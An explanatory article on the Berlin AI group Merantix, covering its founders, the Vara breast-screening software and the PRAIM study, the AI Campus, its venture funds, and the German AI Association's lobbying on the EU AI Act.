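# Merantix, its founders Adrian Locher and Rasmus Rothe, and Berlin's AI Campus

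## The founders and the start of the Merantix venture studio, 2016 to 2020

Merantix is a Berlin group that builds and funds artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Adrian Locher, an entrepreneur from Swiss online retail, and Rasmus Rothe, a computer scientist, founded it in 2016. The group centres on a venture studio, a firm that starts companies by supplying the idea, the team and the first money. It also builds AI systems for outside clients and runs the AI Campus, a shared workplace in Berlin for AI companies and researchers. The studio had produced ten start-ups by November 2023, according to Invest in Berlin's *New Fund for AI Startups* (2023).

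Merantix is small compared with the companies that train the largest AI models, but it matters to AI policy because its founders argue publicly about European AI law and have money at stake in the outcome. Rothe co-founded the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), a trade group for AI companies, in 2018 and has chaired it since November 2025. Some of the companies Merantix has started sell into heavily regulated fields such as medicine, so their history is evidence of how European rules affect young AI firms.

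The European Commission proposed the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, in April 2021. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The riskier a company's use of an AI system, the more duties it has under the Act. The Act bans a few uses outright. High-risk systems need documentation, testing and human oversight. A system can be high-risk either because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that other EU law already regulates (Annex I). Some other systems carry only transparency duties, and most carry few or no new duties. General-purpose AI models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks, have separate rules that depend on their capabilities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's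 *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act.

### The founders before 2016

Locher's earlier company was DeinDeal, a Swiss website that launched in 2010 with daily group-buying offers on goods, hotel stays and local services at half price or less. Locher was chief operating officer and Amir Suissa was chief executive when the Swiss media company Ringier bought 60 percent of DeinDeal in June 2011 (Ringier, 2011). By October 2015, Ringier (2015) was describing it as a wholly owned subsidiary. Locher had therefore built and sold a consumer internet company before Merantix, though it was not an AI business.

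DeinDeal had revenue of more than CHF 100 million in 2023, according to Ringier's *Liberta Partners acquires DeinDeal AG* (2024), which announced the sale of the business to a Munich holding company. In September 2026, a decade after Locher had turned to Merantix, the trade publication IT Reseller reported that DeinDeal was in financial trouble and had applied for a provisional moratorium on its debts.

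Rothe came from research at ETH Zurich, where he worked on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. He wrote with Radu Timofte and Luc Van Gool on estimating a person's age from a single photograph. Their method, DEX (short for "deep expectation"), used a neural network to give a probability to every age from 0 to 100, then averaged the ages, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gave equal probability to 30 and 34 and none to other ages, the estimate was 32. Averaging suits age better than picking the most likely number, because neighbouring ages look alike and a small error is better than a large one. The method also didn't need to locate facial landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth, first.

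The three published a first version in 2015 and a fuller one in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2018. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023) cites both. The same team also presented a paper on predicting people's preferences from images at a leading computer-vision conference in 2016, which *Deep Differentiable Random Forests for Age Estimation* (2019) cites. When Merantix began, one founder had built and sold a company and another knew deep learning on images, a technique that was then moving quickly from laboratories into products.

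### How a venture studio works

Before a company exists, a studio's staff look for an industry problem that software might solve, preferably one where customers already pay people to do the work by hand and where usable data exist. They take the idea to potential customers before building much, to learn whether anyone would buy the product, what it would have to do and who controls the data. The studio drops many ideas at this point, which costs less than failing two years later.

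If an idea passes testing, the studio recruits founders to run the company, often people with experience in the industry or the technology. Sometimes the founders join earlier and test the idea themselves while on a salary. The studio then sets up the company, makes the first investment and lends it engineers, recruiters or lawyers whom a team of two or three could not afford. The founders and the studio divide the shares, usually setting some aside for future employees. Like any start-up, the company then raises money by selling new shares to outside investors, which reduces the existing owners' percentages.

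An ordinary venture fund enters later than a studio: it chooses among existing companies, buys a minority stake and gives advice. When Deutsche Telekom's incubator hubraum set up a Berlin studio with the London firm Founders Factory, Telekom described the venture as a departure for hubraum, whose fund normally invests in existing start-ups. An incubator is closer to a fund in this respect, because it typically offers space, mentoring and perhaps a little money to founders who bring their own idea. People use these terms loosely, and Invest in Berlin described part of Merantix's venture arm as an incubator.

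The usual complaint about studios is that they keep too much of the company. In a hypothetical case, a studio takes 40 percent at the start and the founders 60, and the company then sells 20 percent of itself in each of two funding rounds. The founders end with 38.4 percent. Founders who start without a studio, sell 20 percent to a seed fund and then go through the same two rounds keep 51.2 percent. The difference can put off strong founders. It can also put off later investors, who want the people running the company to gain the most from its success and dislike large shareholders who no longer work on it.

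Defenders of the studio can argue that the comparison leaves out what the founders received: a tested idea, a salary, a technical team, and perhaps a company that would not otherwise exist. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the early work the studio did beyond supplying money and a desk. It is most persuasive for products that need scarce data and official approval before the first sale, because two founders can rarely pay for both.

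### The first fund

Merantix announced its first fund, of €25m, in January 2020. Trusted Insight said that it, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the W.K. Kellogg Foundation were anchor investors, alongside European family offices, which manage wealthy families' money. The fund was for the studio's next batch of companies, after Merantix had built three in the previous three years. In June 2026, when the group closed a €103m successor, The Next Web's *Merantix Capital closes a €103m fund to back early-stage European AI* put the first fund at roughly €30m. Funds often take in more money after the first announcement, which may account for the difference.

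In a statement carried by Silicon Canals, Locher said the investment "underpins Europe's competitive ability" in new technologies and confirmed Berlin's potential for innovation. But both of the foundations that invested are American, so the fund was stronger evidence that foreign institutions would back AI companies in Berlin than that European ones would. Spread over ten companies, the €25m would have come to €2.5m each before the fund's own costs, enough to bring a specialised product to market but not to train very large models.

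### Vara and the German screening study

The first fund's investments included Vara, a Berlin company that makes software for breast-cancer screening, according to Tech.eu (2026). Vara's legal name is MX Healthcare, and its co-founders include Jonas Muff, the chief executive, and Stefan Bunk, the chief technology officer. The software received European certification as a medical device in September 2019, according to the University of Lübeck, four months before Merantix announced the fund.

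Vara's software is meant to help radiologists handle the large volume of mammograms in Germany's screening programme, around 97 percent of which are normal. Two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and if either finds something suspicious, a group of them confers and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The software scores each examination from 0 to 1 and acts only on those at the two ends of the scale. It tags the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it works as a "safety net". The radiologist reads the images first, and if she calls them normal, an alert marks the suspicious region and prompts her to look again. The software uses convolutional networks, which had become standard in Rothe's field. Vara trained and validated them on more than two million images, and radiologists outlined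 findings by hand on more than 200,000 of these, the kind of expensive preparation that a venture studio can fund.

The main evidence that Vara's AI works comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). The study, PRAIM, followed 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Excluding cancelled examinations and missing results left 461,818 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer, and in most cases only one did.

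The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's AI viewer, so the women were not randomly assigned to groups. This disrupted the original analysis plan. Some radiologists used the viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, which was quick, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The control group therefore had a disproportionate share of suspicious cases, and a simple comparison would have made the AI look worse than it was.

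The researchers corrected for this by weighting. For every examination they estimated the probability, *p*, that it would end up in the AI group, given who was reading it and how the AI had classified it. Examinations in the AI group then counted with weight 1 − *p* and those in the control group with weight *p*. Radiologists who used the viewer about half the time thus counted most, and those who always or never used it counted for almost nothing. The correction changes the results a good deal:

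| Per 1,000 women | AI, raw | Control, raw | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 17.6 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). Without adjustment, the difference is about 8 percent. Recalls were clearly higher with AI before adjustment and slightly lower after it. Eisemann and colleagues tested the statistical model in several ways, including a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect and showed almost none (0.8 percent), which makes a statistical accident unlikely. The headline result of 17.6 percent still depends on the model, which a randomised trial would not have needed.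 MASAI, a randomised trial, used AI differently, to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two. It also found about 20 percent more cancers, though with a small rise in recalls.

The kinds of cancer the radiologists found matter as much as the number. More than half of the adjusted increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. Treating those women harms them without helping them. The 7.8 percent increase in invasive cancers was too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers will need two to three years of follow-up to establish whether AI support leads to fewer cancers surfacing between screenings, which would be the real benefit.

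Vara also funded the study and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the PRAIM paper. The paper's competing-interests statement discloses that three authors were Vara employees with stock options and five were radiologists who were also Vara customers. However, two researchers from the University of Lübeck ran the statistical analysis, and the team published the anonymised data and the code, so others can check the adjustment.

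On 2 September 2026 Vara announced a European certificate for a bolder use. Its software may now report clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist looking at them, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026) pointed out that PRAIM had tested something else, namely AI support for human readers. (The same article was wrong to say that the figure of 461,818 women, which Vara used, is not in the paper.)

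PRAIM's closest evidence on the new use is a retrospective calculation in which Eisemann and colleagues assumed that nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7 percent and recalls by 15 percent, and detection would still have been 16.7 percent above the control group's. But this approach would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group caught despite the tag, about one in every 7,700 examinations tagged normal. The true number may be higher, because radiologists in the control group found cancer in such examinations at nearly twice that rate, 25 cases in about 107,000. The counts are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but readers may well look less hard at an image that software has already called normal.

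Vara largely credits the certificate to ATMON, a monitoring system that returns a screening site to full human reading if the AI's performance drifts outside set limits. Vara describes the AI Act's human oversight requirement as one of two obstacles the industry had yet to overcome, and presents ATMON as the solution. MedTech Dive repeated the company's claim that more than half of Germany's organised screening runs on its software. In its own post, Vara says the share is above 60 percent.

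The AI Act plays a smaller part in this than Vara's account suggests. Vara's product is medical-device software, which makes it a high-risk system under Annex I, but the EU has postponed the duties for such systems, including human oversight, until 2 August 2028. Vara earned its 2019 and 2026 certificates under medical-device law, so any costs or customer trust that certification has brought so far are not yet evidence about the AI Act's high-risk rules.

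## The AI Campus and the growth of the group, 2021 to 2026

Merantix had started six companies, including Vara, by 1 April 2021, when it opened the AI Campus on Max-Urich-Straße in Berlin-Gesundbrunnen. From then on, it was also a landlord and host to AI companies it had neither started nor funded.

### How the campus came about

Google, Deutsche Telekom and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) had discussed an AI campus a few years earlier but dropped the plan in 2019, according to Berliner Zeitung's *A visit to Berlin's fresh out of the box AI campus*. Google had separately planned a start-up centre in Kreuzberg, which it gave up in October 2018 after two years of local opposition, according to *Google abandons planned Berlin office hub* (2018).

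In 2019 the Berlin Senate, the city's government, also considered paying DFKI to set up an AI hub, but the plan did not go ahead. The Senate later explained why in its reply to Bozkurt (2024), *AI? KI? OK?*, a written question from a Green member of the state parliament. It said it had put other projects first, including a university AI research centre and a test facility for medical AI, and that the proposed grant had run into problems with EU state-aid law, which limits subsidies to particular businesses.

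The idea for the AI Campus came from Merantix's own office at Oranienburger Tor, where its companies shared 600 square metres and Locher noticed how much the teams learned from each other in the kitchen. He said in an interview three days before the opening (Wischmeyer, 2021, *We do first and then talk*) that planning had begun in mid-2019 with the idea of doing the same thing ten times bigger. Merantix leased the campus building for ten years and invested a seven-figure sum.

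Merantix set up the campus without public money. Locher said that if it had waited for federal or state funding, the campus would not have existed even five years later. By the time he said this, he was talking to politicians about whether they wanted to join in. The Senate's 2024 reply describes several AI projects funded by the city and the federal government, and the campus is not among them. The reply is not a full list of grants, so it does not rule out smaller or later support.

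### Space, rent and legal form

When it opened, the campus had 5,400 square metres on two floors, with room for more than 500 people. Merantix took a fifth of the space. Start-ups, investors, researchers and the AI teams of large companies could rent offices or single desks in the rest if they worked on AI and wanted to exchange ideas with the other tenants. Merantix had let about 70 percent of the space just before the opening, during a pandemic lockdown, and 80 percent by the time Berliner Zeitung visited.

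The campus is laid out more for meetings than for quiet work. It has few closed offices, an 800-square-metre common room and, deliberately, only one coffee machine. In 2021 it held two or three events a week, including talks and workshops, and planned a group for researchers to discuss their papers. Merantix also worked with the Technical University, Humboldt University, the Free University and the Charité hospital to help researchers turn their results into companies.

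One early tenant, the founder of a fashion-software start-up, told Berliner Zeitung that he paid €500 a month for a place in a shared workspace. If each of the roughly 400 places outside the fifth of the campus used by Merantix had rented for the same price, the campus would have taken in €2.4m a year. At an assumed rent of €25 per square metre a month, the building would have cost about €1.6m a year, leaving €0.8m for staff, energy and events. Locher said that the campus would cover its costs once it was almost full and that he and Rothe did not intend to profit from it. These figures are rough because offices and desks have different prices, but they make his claim plausible.

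GABA's *AI Campus Berlin Has Opened its Doors* and Invest in Berlin go further and call the campus not-for-profit, and the booking site behind One Coworking's *Merantix AI Campus Berlin* calls it *gemeinnützig*. In German law that word means a tax status for organisations that serve the public and do not pay out profits to their owners. The appliedAI Institute for Europe in Munich has this status, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH* (2025), an entry in the parliament's lobby register. It is unclear whether the Berlin campus has it. An ordinary company can also let space at cost, and Gesellschaft für Informatik's *A look inside*, a notice for a visit in April 2024, gives the venue as Merantix AG, a stock corporation.

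The campus is valuable to Merantix even without a surplus from rent. Locher said the group's start-ups would make better contacts there and succeed more often, and added, "that's our profit". A landlord who also invests in AI start-ups gets to know promising founders before other investors do.

### How large the campus is now

In June 2026 The Next Web reported that the campus had more than 80 resident companies and some 300 events a year. These are the group's own figures, which Merantix AI Campus also gives in its event listings. The floor space has grown to 6,000 square metres, according to Merantix's *A community that accelerates AI's forward progress*, which still put the number of events at just over 200.

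Merantix's published figures don't show clearly how fast the number of tenants has grown. *The AI Investment Platform*, an earlier Merantix page, mentions over 60 organisations besides the group's own ventures. The April 2024 notice gives "80+ partners and residents", which may include universities and regulators with no desk at the campus. More recent descriptions give 80 or more for residents alone. Either the number of residents has risen since 2024 to match the earlier combined total, or Merantix has described much the same group in different ways.

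The visitor figures are even less precise. Merantix's website gives 50,000 without stating a period, while Motherbase's *Merantix AI Campus* gives 100,000 individuals a year. Over 250 working days, that would be 400 different people a day, nearly as many as the building had places for when it opened. The higher figure is more believable as a count of visits, with regulars counted many times.

### Does the campus keep companies in Berlin?

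Rothe told Berliner Zeitung that too much European research ends up in companies founded in the United States, and partly blamed unclear European regulation. He added, "Ultimately, we can regulate start-ups much better if they are founded in Europe." On this view, the campus should lead to companies that would otherwise have started elsewhere or not at all.

The number of tenants doesn't show whether the campus itself has made a difference, because many of them would have been in Berlin anyway. Berlin was already Germany's most popular location for AI start-ups two years before the campus opened, according to *In 2019, Berlin is the most popular city in Germany for start-ups* (Wolfenstein, 2019). The campus also selects tenants who like to network, and such founders may do better wherever they work.

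A fair test of the campus's effect would compare tenants with similar companies that applied when the campus had no room, or with AI start-ups of the same age in other Berlin offices. Researchers would follow both groups for several years to see which companies survived, raised money, hired people and stayed in the city. To find out whether the campus leads to new companies, they would also need to know how co-founders met and what they had planned to do before that. Neither Merantix nor the city appears to have published such a study.

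The basic data are poor too. In 2019, two Christian Democrat members of the state parliament asked whether AI graduates stayed in Berlin. The Senate replied that it could not say, because the universities' graduate surveys did not cover the subject and there was no common definition of AI training (Grasse and Hausmann 2019, *Themenbereich Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)*). Counts of AI start-ups also vary, even within one press release. Berlin Partner's *#ai_berlin hub launches* (2025) puts more than 30 percent of Germany's 687 AI start-ups in Berlin, or a little over 200, but also says that 61 percent of the city's more than 550 AI companies are start-ups, or about 335.

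The remaining evidence is testimony from founders. The tenant who paid €500 said that he met customers and other founders at the campus. Mitchell Duffy, the American-born founder of Cambrium, called networking there a decisive advantage. Both spoke in the campus's first year, too early to know how their companies would fare. Cambrium also came out of Merantix's studio and does its laboratory work in Berlin-Buch, so it would probably have existed without the campus. The evidence is consistent with the campus being a useful workplace, but it doesn't establish that the campus has increased the number of AI companies in Berlin.

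### The city's own hub

The Senate returned to its plan for a hub in August 2023, when it sent a questionnaire to twelve AI institutions and received seven replies. It budgeted €725,000 for each of 2024 and 2025, but in April 2024 it was still checking what the law allowed and could not name an opening date. The #ai_berlin hub finally opened on 22 October 2025 at CIC Berlin, a commercial innovation campus. This was four and a half years after Locher had said that waiting for public money would take more than five, so he was slightly too pessimistic about the date. The hub is also a much smaller thing than the campus he had built:

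| | AI Campus | #ai_berlin hub |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | April 2021 | October 2025 |
| Run by | Merantix | Berlin Partner, the city's business development agency |
| First money | Seven-figure sum from Merantix | €725,000 from the city for 2025 |
| Space | 5,400 square metres, over 500 places | Six workspaces |
| Main work | Letting space, hosting events | Advice, contacts, events |

Berlin Partner's hub hardly competes with the AI Campus, because Berlin Partner uses the six workspaces for its own team, which directs companies to support programmes and introduces them to partners across the city. A start-up could rent a desk from Merantix and go to the hub for advice on grants. Berlin Partner eventually has to make the hub pay for itself, which will be difficult without rental income.

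Far more public money has gone to K.I.E.Z., an AI start-up centre that the Berlin universities and the Charité opened in November 2021. It could draw up to €9.4m over four years, 95 percent of it from the federal government, according to the reply to Bozkurt. Google has since returned with its own AI centre, which Invest in Berlin says will host around 200 events a year. Because so many programmes serve the same founders, it would be hard to measure the effect of any one of them.

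### The €103m fund

On 4 June 2026 Merantix Capital, the part of the group that runs the studio and the funds, announced the final close of a €103m fund. In November 2023 it had been aiming for €100m, so raising the money took at least two and a half years. Half of the fund is for studio companies, whose founders work with Merantix at the campus before they have settled on an idea. The other half is for direct investments in young European companies started outside the studio. Most of these companies will apply AI in established industries such as logistics, manufacturing and healthcare.

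Merantix plans about 40 investments of €1m to €3m each. Dividing the fund's €103m by 40 gives roughly €2.6m per company, but the fund also has to pay its managers. If they charged 2 percent a year for ten years, a common arrangement, about €82m would be left, or €2.1m per company. Venture funds usually also hold some money back to invest again in the companies that do well, which makes the first cheques smaller.

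Direct investment also gives Merantix less control over the price when it invests alongside others, according to Invest in Berlin, which reported that the group had given its studio companies a standard €1m for 15 percent of the shares until 2023. If Merantix took only that 15 percent, the terms were generous for a studio. After two later rounds in which the company sold 20 percent each time, the founders would still have owned 54 percent between them, compared with 51 percent if they had first sold 20 percent to a seed fund instead. The usual complaint that studios take too much would then not apply to Merantix, but it would if the group also received shares for its work in setting up the company.

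The investors include the asset manager Union Investment, the forklift maker Jungheinrich, KPMG Germany, family offices and two American foundations. Besides a financial return, some of them get early access to AI start-ups and the chance to try the start-ups' products in their own operations. A start-up with warehouse software could gain its first customer this way, and Jungheinrich could learn early about a technology that might change its business. But a pilot project with an investor in the fund is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a company with no such tie.

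By the time of the announcement, the fund had invested in several companies. Droidrun builds tools for AI agents that work on mobile phones. Arqh, which plans logistics, raised $3.8m in a round that Merantix Capital joined, and Outpost Bio, which applies AI to human microbiology, raised $3.5m in a round that the firm co-led, according to Deep Tech Week. Others have not yet been announced.

### Momentum, London and Davos

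Merantix Momentum builds AI systems for corporate and public clients. Its legal name is Merantix Labs GmbH, according to Merantix Labs' *Processing of (personal) data by the entity in charge*, and in 2021 Locher named Merantix Labs as one of the places where the studio found ideas for companies. It has more than 70 engineers, according to The Next Web, and handles over 100 projects a year, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin AI Fund Merantix Closes €103M Round* (2026). That is well under a year of one engineer's work per project, so most of the projects must be small. According to Merantix AI Campus's invitation to the group's tenth anniversary, more than 250 "solutions" were in use across industry and government over the whole decade. At 100 projects a year, Momentum would pass that number in two and a half years, so either the pace is recent or many projects never lead to a system that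 the client keeps using.

The group also runs the London AI Hub and AI House Davos. Merantix Capital has an investment team in London. AI House, which Merantix founded in 2023, is a venue for talks and debates during the World Economic Forum, and Merantix claims 60 events, 168 speakers and 5,000 visitors for it. Neither venue is likely to affect the group's finances much, but in Davos the group's founders meet ministers and the heads of large companies.

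### What became of the portfolio companies

The studio has grown more slowly than Locher expected. In March 2021 he told Wischmeyer that Merantix had spun off six companies and would add four or five that year. By November 2023 the total was ten, an increase of four in over two and a half years. He had also said that the group discussed more than a thousand ideas a year and took only four into incubation in 2020, so the slow pace may reflect high standards as much as difficulty.

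The anniversary invitation gives a total of more than 20 companies "built" as of 2026, but does not list them or explain whether the total includes companies that Merantix only invested in. Deep Tech Week and the directory Pampam together name twelve, including Deltia, GraphTX, Ovom Care, Ficus Health and the legal-AI company Libra. Some of the rest may still be working in secret, and others may have closed, changed their names or been sold. The announcements of the new fund mention only four companies from the first fund: revel8, Deltia, Vara and Cambrium. A fund advertises its best investments, so these four are a poor guide to how the others did.

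Cambrium, which might become a success outside medicine, uses AI to design proteins and then produces them by fermentation. Its first product was a vegan collagen for cosmetics. Having a product is an achievement for a young biotech company, but it doesn't show whether investors will make money. To work that out, they need to know the price at which each company was eventually sold or listed on a stock exchange and how much the fund lost on the failures, but Merantix's public totals include neither.

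The best outside sign of the first fund's progress is that two of its three anchor investors, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, also invested in the second. As investors, they would have seen accounts that the public has not. Their decision to invest again suggests that they were satisfied, although investors often have to decide on a second fund before the first has sold most of its companies.

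## The German AI Association and the making of the AI Act, 2018 to 2024

In March 2018, three years before the AI Campus opened, AI companies founded the German AI Association, a lobby group, and Rothe joined its first board with Fabian Beringer and Jörg Bienert. Bienert was president during the AI Act negotiations. The association had more than 50 member companies by June 2018 and around 450 by early 2024.

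### The nine-point plan of 2018

More than 40 members, all volunteers, wrote the first position paper, KI Bundesverband's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018). They warned that Germany was falling behind in AI research and that the EU's data protection law, which had taken effect a month earlier, left AI companies unsure what they could do. They proposed a nine-point plan. Three of the points came with a price:

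- at least €5bn a year more for AI start-ups and small companies, from governments, EU programmes and private investors
- at least €1bn a year for a European programme of "moonshots", research projects that are likely to fail but would change a great deal if they worked
- at least €1bn a year for joint projects between AI companies and established industry

The plan also included a research hub with at least 1,000 researchers, lessons about data from the third year of school, a public information campaign and a German ethics council for AI. The association wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it, and rules that would apply for a limited time and need regular updating. It also wanted mandatory pools of public and company data, which would have helped its members train their systems.

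The association put planned federal spending on AI at about €27m a year. In its AI strategy of November 2018, the government promised far more, about €3bn up to 2025, and it raised this to €5bn in 2020. Over seven years, €5bn is about €710m a year, a tenth of the €7bn a year in the association's plan. The two sums are not directly comparable because the plan's total included private and European money, but its joint projects with industry alone would have cost more each year than the whole federal strategy.

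### The 2022 survey of start-ups

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. In autumn 2022 the association tested this estimate in a survey with appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, and AI networks in five other countries. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) contains the results, which come from 113 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms.

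A third of the start-ups expected their main product to be high-risk. The organisers gave a range of 33 to 50 percent, probably to allow for respondents who were unsure. About half of the start-ups thought the Act would slow their AI work, and around 16 percent expected it to help their business. The share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI was 16 percent in the summary but 12 percent in the main text. Among the investors, 73 percent (about eleven firms) expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive.

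In a random sample of 113, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the true share of high-risk start-ups would still be well above 15 percent. But the start-ups chose whether to answer, and those that expected trouble from the Act had more reason to do so. A true share of 15 percent would produce the survey's result if high-risk start-ups were about three times as likely as others to respond, which is quite possible for a long questionnaire about regulation. A true share of 5 percent is less plausible, because they would have had to be almost ten times as likely to respond.

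The start-ups also classified themselves, and a third of them had not looked into the Act before the survey, so they may have rated their systems' risk too high or too low. In the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), the computer scientists and lawyers on the team each recognised some high-risk systems that the other group missed.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published by the appliedAI Institute for Europe in 2026, provides better evidence and covers 628 German AI start-ups. The researchers classified the start-ups from public descriptions, using a language model and human reviewers, so the results didn't depend on who chose to answer a survey. Of the 559 start-ups they could classify, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk. This figure is probably somewhat high, because they counted each start-up by its riskiest product and ignored the Act's exemptions for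 minor tasks. Even so, the Commission's estimate is probably too low for start-ups, as the 2022 survey indicated, though the survey overstated the gap.

The survey's organisers concluded that lawmakers should narrow the criteria to bring the high-risk share closer to the Commission's forecast of 5 to 15 percent. This doesn't follow, because the Commission wasn't setting a target. If more start-ups than expected are working on medical or hiring decisions, more people are exposed to the risks the Act is meant to reduce.

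In the 2026 study, high-risk start-ups had so far raised €7.2m on average, against €5.7m for low-risk ones, although the investors had expected high-risk companies to become less attractive. Some of that money may have come before investors took the Act seriously.

The survey also includes an interview with a founder whose company was developing software to predict dangerous pressure in the brains of intensive-care patients. The founder said that certification under medical-device law would cost €300,000 to €400,000 and that the wait for an assessment was around 12 months. With the AI Act to comply with as well, the company was seriously considering giving up high-risk work and concentrating on its software for the creative arts. The founder could not estimate what the Act would cost, so its main effect on the company at that stage was uncertainty.

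### The trilogue paper of July 2023

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, which added duties for developers of foundation models (called general-purpose AI models in the final Act). The same day KI Bundesverband (2023) accused Parliament of an unfounded fear of new technology and proposed replacing the new duties with a general requirement to label AI-generated content. The final Act includes much of that requirement. Bitkom (2023), a larger trade association, had already warned in May that too much regulation could drive AI out of Europe.

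Parliament's vote opened the way for the trilogue, the closing negotiation between Commission, Council and Parliament. The association set out its demands for it in KI Bundesverband's *Towards the finish line* (2023). Rothe was one of eleven authors, with Bienert, the law professor Philipp Hacker and the AI professor Patrick Glauner among the others. The final Act met few of the demands in full:

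| Demand | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI as systems trained on data | Also covers some logic-based systems, but not software that only follows rules written by people | Partly met |
| Limit the high-risk list to crucial areas such as infrastructure and essential services | Keeps education, employment, policing and others, but exempts systems for minor or preparatory tasks | Partly met |
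| Measure an AI system's risk against that of a person doing the same task | Contains no such test | Refused |
| Leave out products that other EU law already regulates | Keeps medical devices and machinery, but leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own sectors' laws | Partly met |
| Attach high-risk duties to uses of foundation models, not to the models | Does not class the models as high-risk, but gives their developers separate duties | Partly met |
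| Protect free open-source developers from liability for commercial use | Exempts them from some duties, but does not settle liability | Partly met |
| Order technical standards quickly and involve industry | Tells the Commission to do both | Met |
| Ease the burden on small companies | Keeps the main duties, but offers simpler documentation, lower fees, training and priority in sandboxes | Partly met |
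| Set up an EU investment plan for AI, partly through funds | Contains no such plan | Refused |

The Act met some of the association's demands, but not necessarily because the association had made them. For example, both Council and Parliament had added a test of "significant risk" to the high-risk rules before the paper appeared, and the association merely welcomed it.

The proposed definition would have kept ordinary software out of the Act, which was a reasonable aim, but it would also have excluded hand-written rules that decide whether someone gets a loan or a benefit. A wrong refusal does the same harm whether or not the software learned from data. The definition would also still have covered some simple software, because even a basic statistical forecast is trained on data. The association recognised this and asked for a further distinction to leave out "simply trained systems".

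Comparing AI with a person can't replace testing, because a company has to test its software to show that it is no riskier than a person. Testing and documentation are a large part of what the high-risk rules require. Vara's comparison with radiologists took a study of more than 460,000 women and still left important questions open. After the tests, a human comparison could help regulators decide how much remaining risk to accept, since strict rules might keep patients from software that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor.

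The association's complaint about overlapping laws had stronger support. The interviews with companies in *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) suggest that companies struggle most where the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, and that the Act itself is not the main obstacle. This supports the association's demand to avoid double regulation, but not its broader claim that the Act's approach was wrong.

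### Who should answer for foundation models?

In a statement for the 2023 paper, Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, argued that a developer cannot reduce risks or judge bias without knowing what customers will use the model for. His argument is reasonable, because a bias that hardly matters in a tool for summarising invoices could be serious in one for ranking job applicants.

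But only the developer can fix some problems, because it chose the training data and can test the model before release and retrain it. A fault it leaves in may turn up in thousands of products. Another contributor, Sina Youn of the start-up super.ai, complained that her company, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract information from documents, could only hope OpenAI would do what the Act required. She meant this as a criticism of the Act, but it is also a good argument for giving model developers duties of their own. The appliedAI Institute likewise found that start-ups' ability to comply depends on the information they get from model developers.

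The association's detailed proposal was less opposed to such duties than its language suggested. The association wanted developers to be open with the authorities about their training data, document cybersecurity tests and run their models through standard tests under a certification authority. The proposal set no size threshold for these tests, whereas the final Act requires model evaluations only for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A small European developer might therefore have faced more testing under the association's proposal than under the law it criticised.

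In the foreword, Bienert argued that large American and Chinese companies could cope with any regulation and would even ask for more, because it kept competitors out. The point about cost is sound. The Commission's supporting study put the first-year cost of compliance for one high-risk product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company of 50 people. A large company would hardly notice that sum, but it could pay three employees for a year, and a survey cited in the paper found that German AI start-ups had three employees on average.

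His prediction about the large companies fits the negotiations less well. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, documents Google and Microsoft lobbying to weaken the duties on foundation models. In March 2023 Microsoft had asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which was close to the association's position. The difference in costs was a good reason to spare small developers, and the computing threshold largely did so. Hacker, who had co-written the association's paper, said at a Science Media Center Germany (2023) briefing in December that he was very pleased with the emerging deal, including a compromise on foundation models.

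### Rothe's call for public money

Rothe's own statement in the paper was mainly about money. He called regulatory sandboxes "commendable" but doubted that products tested in them would easily reach the market. He wanted "substantial funding for ethically responsible AI startups and AI investment funds", with a committee to choose which start-ups and funds received it. The association made a similar formal demand for an EU investment plan that would work partly through funds and reserve the money for European AI companies.

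Merantix could have gained from this. It already managed one such fund and was raising a second by the end of the year. At a fee of 2 percent, €20m of public money would bring a fund manager €400,000 a year even if the investments did badly. Fund managers usually also take a share of any profits. The paper named Rothe as a co-founder of Merantix but did not mention its funds.

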